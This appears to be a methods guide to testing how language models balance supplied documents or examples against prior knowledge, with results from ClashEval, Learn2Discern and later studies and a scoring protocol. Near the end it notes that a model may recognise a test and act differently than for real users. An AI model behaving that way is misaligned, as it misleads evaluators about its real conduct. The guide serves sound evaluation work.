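| Policy | Correct context | Incorrect context | Situated faithfulness | Accuracy if 5% of contexts are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the context | 100% | 0% | 50% | 95% |
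| Always keep to the prior | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Ideal | 100% | 70% | 85% | 98.5% |

The score puts the policy of always following the context last, but that policy comes close to the ideal when only 5% of contexts are wrong. The score treats correct and incorrect contexts as equally common. If w is the share of contexts that are wrong, accuracy in use is

(1 − w) × accuracy with correct context + w × accuracy with incorrect context

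Always following the context gives more right answers than always keeping to the prior as long as fewer than 30% of contexts are wrong.

GPT-4o came close to this example in Huang and colleagues' experiments. It answered 70.8% of questions correctly without a passage, so its highest possible score was 85.4%. With a plain prompt, it was right about 93% of the time when the passage was correct and 15% when the passage was wrong, for a score of 53.9%. It would have scored better by ignoring every passage. But if only 5% of passages had been wrong, the same rates would have given an accuracy of about 89%, well above the 70.8% it achieved without passages.

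How much harm each kind of error does also matters. If the context is wrong for 5% of 1,000 questions, a model that always follows it makes 50 errors, all of them repetitions of a false context. A model that always keeps to its prior makes 300 errors. Always following is still the worse policy if repeating a false context does more than six times as much harm as an ordinary wrong answer. To choose a model, a developer therefore needs to estimate how often the context will be wrong and how much harm each kind of error will do, in addition to knowing the model's situated faithfulness score.

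### ClashEval and its successors

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) was an early test that included both kinds of conflict. It has 1,294 questions about drug doses, Olympic records, news, years, names and places, each with a document that contains the answer. Wu and colleagues altered the answers in the documents by multiplying most numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moving years by up to a century, and changing names slightly, substantially or comically. For example, "Bob Green" could become "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface".

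The table shows what six models of the time did when only one source was right. The last column is the average of the second and fourth, so a model that always followed the document, or never did, would score 50%.

| Model | Kept its prior when only that was right | Adopted the false document | Followed the document when only that was right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 90.1% | 74.3% |
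| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 88.1% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 86.0% | 62.4% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 90.3% | 61.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 84.1% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 79.3% | 50.0% |

Wu and colleagues also list a "context bias" of 30.4% for GPT-4o. This is half of 60.8%, evidently because it counts the same errors as a share of both kinds of conflict combined. Comparing published figures therefore requires checking what each percentage is a share of.

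Models were less likely to adopt a document's answer the further it was from the truth. Without a document, GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation, while the reference answer was 30 mg. It accepted a document that gave 45 mg but rejected one that gave 300 mg. Models were also less likely to adopt a document's answer when they had been confident in their own. Depending on the subject, when the probability of a model's own answer rose by 10 percentage points, the model became 1 to 4.5 points less likely to prefer the document.

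Wu and colleagues used this pattern to choose between a model's answers with and without a document. They ranked its confidence in each answer against its usual confidence under the same condition, then kept the answer with the higher rank. GPT-4o's average rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, although it also rejected correct documents more often. To test whether the gain came simply from favouring the prior, they replaced randomly chosen answers with the model's prior answers until it rejected correct documents just as often. That gave an average of 57.5%, so the confidence rule had made the model better at telling correct documents from incorrect ones. The same comparison would be a good check on any method meant to make a model more sceptical.

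Wu and colleagues deliberately included far more false documents than a search would normally return, so their figures don't show how often these models go wrong in ordinary use. The figures also cover only models that developers have long since replaced.

Luo and colleagues ran a follow-up test with more convincing falsehoods on five newer models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B. A separate model wrote each document without knowing whether the answer it was defending was right. On questions all five models knew the answer to, they chose the document's wrong answer more than half the time overall. They resisted falsehoods best on FaithEval, an older set of openly counterfactual passages. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 kept to their own knowledge most often. Newer models evidently still defer to well-written falsehoods, but this test differs too much from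 its predecessor to show how much models have improved since 2024.

### Misjudging a source or failing to use the judgement

A model may trust an unreliable source because it lacks information about the source's reliability, or because it has that information and doesn't use it. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) separate these faults with a test called Learn2Discern. They ask a model a question with a numerical answer, tell it that a named news site gave a particular figure, and ask for an updated answer. The figure is the true answer multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. The 132 sites vary in popularity and in how reliable independent raters judge them to be.

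The test measures source discernment by the rank correlation between a site's reliability and how far the model changes its answer. Zero means no relationship. It also measures truth discernment, the correlation between the size of the change and how much the claim could improve the answer:

improvement = distance of the first answer from the truth − distance of the claim from the truth

If the truth is 100 and the model's first answer is 80, a claim of 100 has an improvement of 20 and a claim of 200 has an improvement of −80. The model should change its answer more in response to the claim of 100.

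Source discernment was between 0.02 and 0.06 across 13 models. GPT-5, one of the newest, scored 0.03, although it had the best truth discernment (0.22) and kept 92% of its right answers when given a false figure. The models responded slightly more to a site's popularity than to its reliability. Newer and larger models were better at truth discernment but not at source discernment.

To find the cause, Ashkinaze and colleagues had models rate each site's reliability before they reconsidered their answers. These ratings correlated at 0.41 with independent raters' scores, so the models judged sources moderately well. The changes in their answers correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings but only 0.09 with the independent ones. The models therefore misjudged some sources and also did not fully use their own judgements.

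A developer can give better reliability figures to a model that misjudges its sources, but a model that ignores its own judgement needs training or a program that does the weighing for it. Asking a model for a rating encourages it to use that rating, so the score of 0.46 may overstate how much models use their judgement when nobody asks for one. Even an ideal reasoner would score below 1, because how much a model should change its answer also depends on how far the claim is from its first answer and how confident it was in that answer.

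A tester can invent sources to avoid the difficulty of rating real ones. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) gave six models a log of river forecasts in a fictional village. One forecaster had been right in 18 weeks out of 20 and another in 10. The models then rated the probability that a new forecast from each was correct. If both river levels were equally likely beforehand, the formula (k + 1)/(n + 2), where k is the number of correct forecasts out of n, gives 86% for the better forecaster and 50% for the other, a difference of 36 points. The models' differences ranged from 15.5 points for Llama-3.3-70B to 41.1 for Qwen3.5-27B.

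Guan also asked the models how many forecasts each person had got right and whom they would consult. All six chose the better forecaster at least 96% of the time, so Llama's small difference did not come from failing to recognise who was better. Llama also gave the better forecaster almost no extra credit on the hidden causes of village events, such as a recurring fever, while the other five gave 18 to 30 points. That caution is defensible, since someone who is good at forecasting rivers may not be a better judge of fevers. A test of stated reliability should use a track record on the same kind of question.

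### What to vary

A single prompt can't show when a model starts following the examples over what it already knows. The tester should start from one standard prompt and change one variable at a time, because testing every combination would take thousands of prompts. The exceptions are the number of examples and the share of flipped labels, which are worth varying together because each affects how to interpret the other.

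| Variable | Values to try | What a good policy does |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 64 | Overrides the prior once the evidence outweighs it |
| Share of labels flipped | 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% | Reverses its labels only near 100%, and flags a mixture |
| Position of one odd label | First, middle, last | Gives the same answer each time |
| Where the examples come from | User, developer, attached file, web page | Takes labelling rules only from a source with authority |
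| Stated reliability, with two labels | 5%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 95% | Moves towards the source's answer above 50% and away from it below |
| Plausibility of a false claim | Absurd, doubtful, convincing | Compares the claim with what it knows and mentions any conflict |
| Stakes | Private notes, public leaflet | Asks or flags more readily when a mistake would cost more |

Luo and colleagues embedded false documents in realistic requests, such as updating personal notes or drafting an official leaflet, and varied the plausibility of the documents and the stakes of the requests. As the documents became more plausible, the share of responses that mentioned a conflict fell from nearly all to about a quarter. Higher stakes had little effect on how often models mentioned a conflict, and only GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 became less willing to carry out the task.

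They also varied the format, from a social-media post to a scientific article, and argue that a model should be more cautious with a false claim in a more authoritative format. That makes sense if readers are more likely to believe the claim in that format. But an authoritative format is also some evidence that a claim is true, so a tester should count a model's greater trust as an error only if the tester already knows the claim is false.

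### Comparing the curves with the ideal

Comparing a model with the ideal change in log odds requires a prompt that supplies the figures for the calculation. It might state that one project in ten reverses its labels and that each label has an independent 5% chance of being a mistake. The log odds of a reversal then start at −2.20 (a probability of 10%) and rise by 2.94 with each flipped label, to 0.75 (68%) after one and 3.69 (98%) after two.

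The tester can ask the model for the probability at each step, convert it to log odds and plot it beside the ideal line. If the model's line starts in the wrong place, that indicates a poor prior, and a wrong slope indicates that it gives each example too much or too little weight. The tester can also state that all the labels came from one spreadsheet and that one spreadsheet in a thousand has its codes swapped. The ideal line then levels off, and a model whose confidence keeps rising is treating dependent examples as independent.

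Testers can also estimate log odds from repeated answers. If a model gives an answer k times in n attempts, Guo and colleagues, in their study of hints from professors and dogs, calculate

log odds = ln((k + ½) / (n − k + ½))

The added halves keep the result finite when k is 0 or n. Suppose a model labels a review "negative" in 50 of 200 attempts, and in 120 of 200 after a source described as 90% reliable has called it "negative". The log odds rise from −1.09 to 0.40, a change of 1.50. The ideal change is 2.20, so the model moved about two-thirds as far as it should have. With 200 attempts, the formula can only give values between about −6 and 6, so it underestimates changes in answers that are already nearly certain.

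Varying a source's stated reliability and measuring the slope of the model's response is more informative than testing one value, because a model that favours every suggestion equally can match the ideal at a single value by luck. When Guo and colleagues raised a source's stated accuracy from 5% to 95%, the log odds should have risen by 5.89. They rose by 1.46 in a small Qwen model and 0.40 in a small Gemma model.

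Repeated answers measure a model's choices, and a good decision-maker doesn't choose in proportion to its beliefs. If "negative" is 68% likely and both errors are equally bad, the model should answer "negative" every time. The tester should compare the model's stated probabilities with the ideal log odds, and its choices with the threshold set by how bad each error is.

### Scoring questions and notes

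For some items, the best response is to ask the user or to answer with a note. A simple right-or-wrong score would penalise both. The tester can instead score each response by its expected loss in hours. The table uses the earlier figures for a batch of reviews: ten hours for a wrong reversal, two for a missed one, half an hour for a question and six minutes (0.1 hours) for a note. A note cuts the loss from either error to one hour. In the last column, the user has explained nothing and the two intentions are equally likely.

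| Response | User confirmed the reversal | Labels are corrupted | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed labels, no note | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Ordinary labels, no note | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Reversed labels with a note | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Ordinary labels with a note | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Question | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the three situations are equally common, the best policy loses an average of 0.17 hours per item, while a model that always asks loses 0.5 hours. Always asking is better than always giving the same kind of label, but it wastes time whenever the user has already explained. The test should also include ordinary prompts with no conflict, to catch unnecessary questions and notes.

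A model should get credit for asking whether the labels are reversed only if it uses the answer. To test this, the tester should confirm the reversal in some runs, deny it in others, and check whether the model's subsequent labels match the answer. If the model adds a note, it should say that the examples conflict with what it already knows. A general reminder to check the results doesn't count.

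Luo and colleagues separately score whether the model carries out the task, mentions the conflict, corrects the false claim, distinguishes the document's claims from its own, and leaves the reader able to check them. If the model refuses, they also record whether it suggests an alternative. GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the error, while Sonnet 5 refused more often and was less likely to mention the conflict when it did the task.

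They also read the models' reasoning. In their multiple-choice test, only about a third of the answers mentioned a conflict, although every document contained one. Gemini and the two open models mentioned the conflict considerably more often in their reasoning than in their answers. A scorer should credit a warning only if it appears where the user will see it, but should also record the reasoning, because a model that detects a conflict but doesn't report it needs a different remedy from one that never detects it.

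### How a test can mislead

If a test uses public film reviews, a model may have memorised their labels during training, which makes its prior look stronger than it would be on new reviews. Ashkinaze and colleagues reduced this risk by generating questions from old surveys and economic records, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. The tester also has to measure the prior again for each model and regroup the questions. GPT-4o could answer only 8.8% of ClashEval's news questions without the articles, because the questions concerned events of March 2024, but a model trained since then may answer many of them correctly.

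An answer in the wrong format can look like poor judgement. In ClashEval, Llama 3 gave neither its own answer nor the document's in 26.3% of the cases where only its prior was right. Some of those answers may have been confused, and others may only have been hard for a program to read. Leaving out unreadable answers, however, makes a model look better than it is. Krishna Kumar excluded them, and for one collection of film reviews they made up 12.2% of the answers that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave without examples. The model was right on 92.4% of the rest, which is about 81% of all the reviews. It is safest to report unreadable answers separately and inspect a sample of them.

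An average can hide opposite errors. In Learn2Discern, models moved a wrong answer towards the truth in 21.3% of trials and away from it in 22.1%, so averaging the movements would make the models look as if they hardly respond to claims. The tester should report each group's results separately before combining them.

Some measures can't detect what they are meant to, like the override rate that was bound to be zero for any model. A quick way to check a measure is to write four small programs and score their output as if it came from a model. One program always follows the examples, one always keeps to the prior, one answers at random, and one gives the ideal response from the answer key. If the ideal program doesn't come first, or all four get the same score, the measure is faulty. Otherwise, the ideal program's score is the highest any model could achieve.

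Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested. A list of film reviews with every label reversed and no explanation looks much like the published experiments, which are probably described in recent models' training data. A model that recognises the experiment might reverse its labels for that reason, even if it would not do so for a real user. Testers can check for this by placing the examples in a realistic task, such as a spreadsheet with other columns and a deadline, and comparing the results with those from the bare list. Asking a model what it would do cannot replace this comparison. Luo and colleagues found cases in which a model rated a document as fully plausible when asked directly, but objected to it when asked to use it.

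### A sample protocol

1. Collect real prompts and write each item in four versions: reversal confirmed, labels corrupted, no explanation, and ordinary labels with no conflict. Add factual questions with correct and incorrect examples.
2. Write down the best response to each item and the cost of the others before running any model.
3. Ask each question 20 times without examples, and group the questions by whether the prior is right.
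4. Run all the versions, with at least 100 items in each group. A result near 50% then has a margin of error of about 10 points.
5. Change one variable at a time and compare the curves with the ideal.
6. Record errors from following, errors from keeping to the prior, questions, notes and unreadable answers separately.
7. Score the four simple programs in the same way.
8. Weight the results by how common each situation is in real use and by what each error costs.

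Here are results for two invented models. The hours lost use the costs in the scoring table.

| Measure (all figures invented) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right without examples | 70% | 70% |
| Right when examples and prior are both right | 100% | 100% |
| Right when only the examples are right | 90% | 20% |
| Right when only the prior is right | 50% | 80% |
| Right when both are wrong | 0% | 0% |
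| Situated faithfulness | 66% | 66% |
| Accuracy if 5% of examples are wrong | 93.9% | 75.0% |
| Hours lost per item, reversal confirmed | 0 | 0.8 |
| Hours lost per item, labels corrupted | 3.0 | 0 |
| Hours lost per item, no explanation | 4.1 | 0.75 |
| Needless questions or notes | 1% | 9% |
| Unreadable answers | 0% | 0% |
| Rise in log odds from 5% to 95% stated reliability (ideal 5.89) | 4.4 | 0.6 |

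The two models have the same situated faithfulness score, but a developer should usually prefer one over the other. For factual questions where 5% of the examples are wrong, Model A is much better. Model B would be preferable only if abandoning a correct prior for a false example did more than 19 times as much harm as ignoring a correct example.

For labels, the choice between Model A and Model B depends on how often users explain themselves. If the three situations are equally common, Model A loses an average of 2.4 hours per item and Model B loses about half an hour, slightly more than a program that always asks. But if 90% of users confirm the reversal and the other two situations make up 5% each, Model A loses 0.36 hours and Model B loses 0.76.

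In the last row, Model A responds strongly to stated reliability, so marking doubtful examples as doubtful could prevent many of its errors. Model B barely responds, so its developer would do better to check the examples first and train the model to use the good ones.
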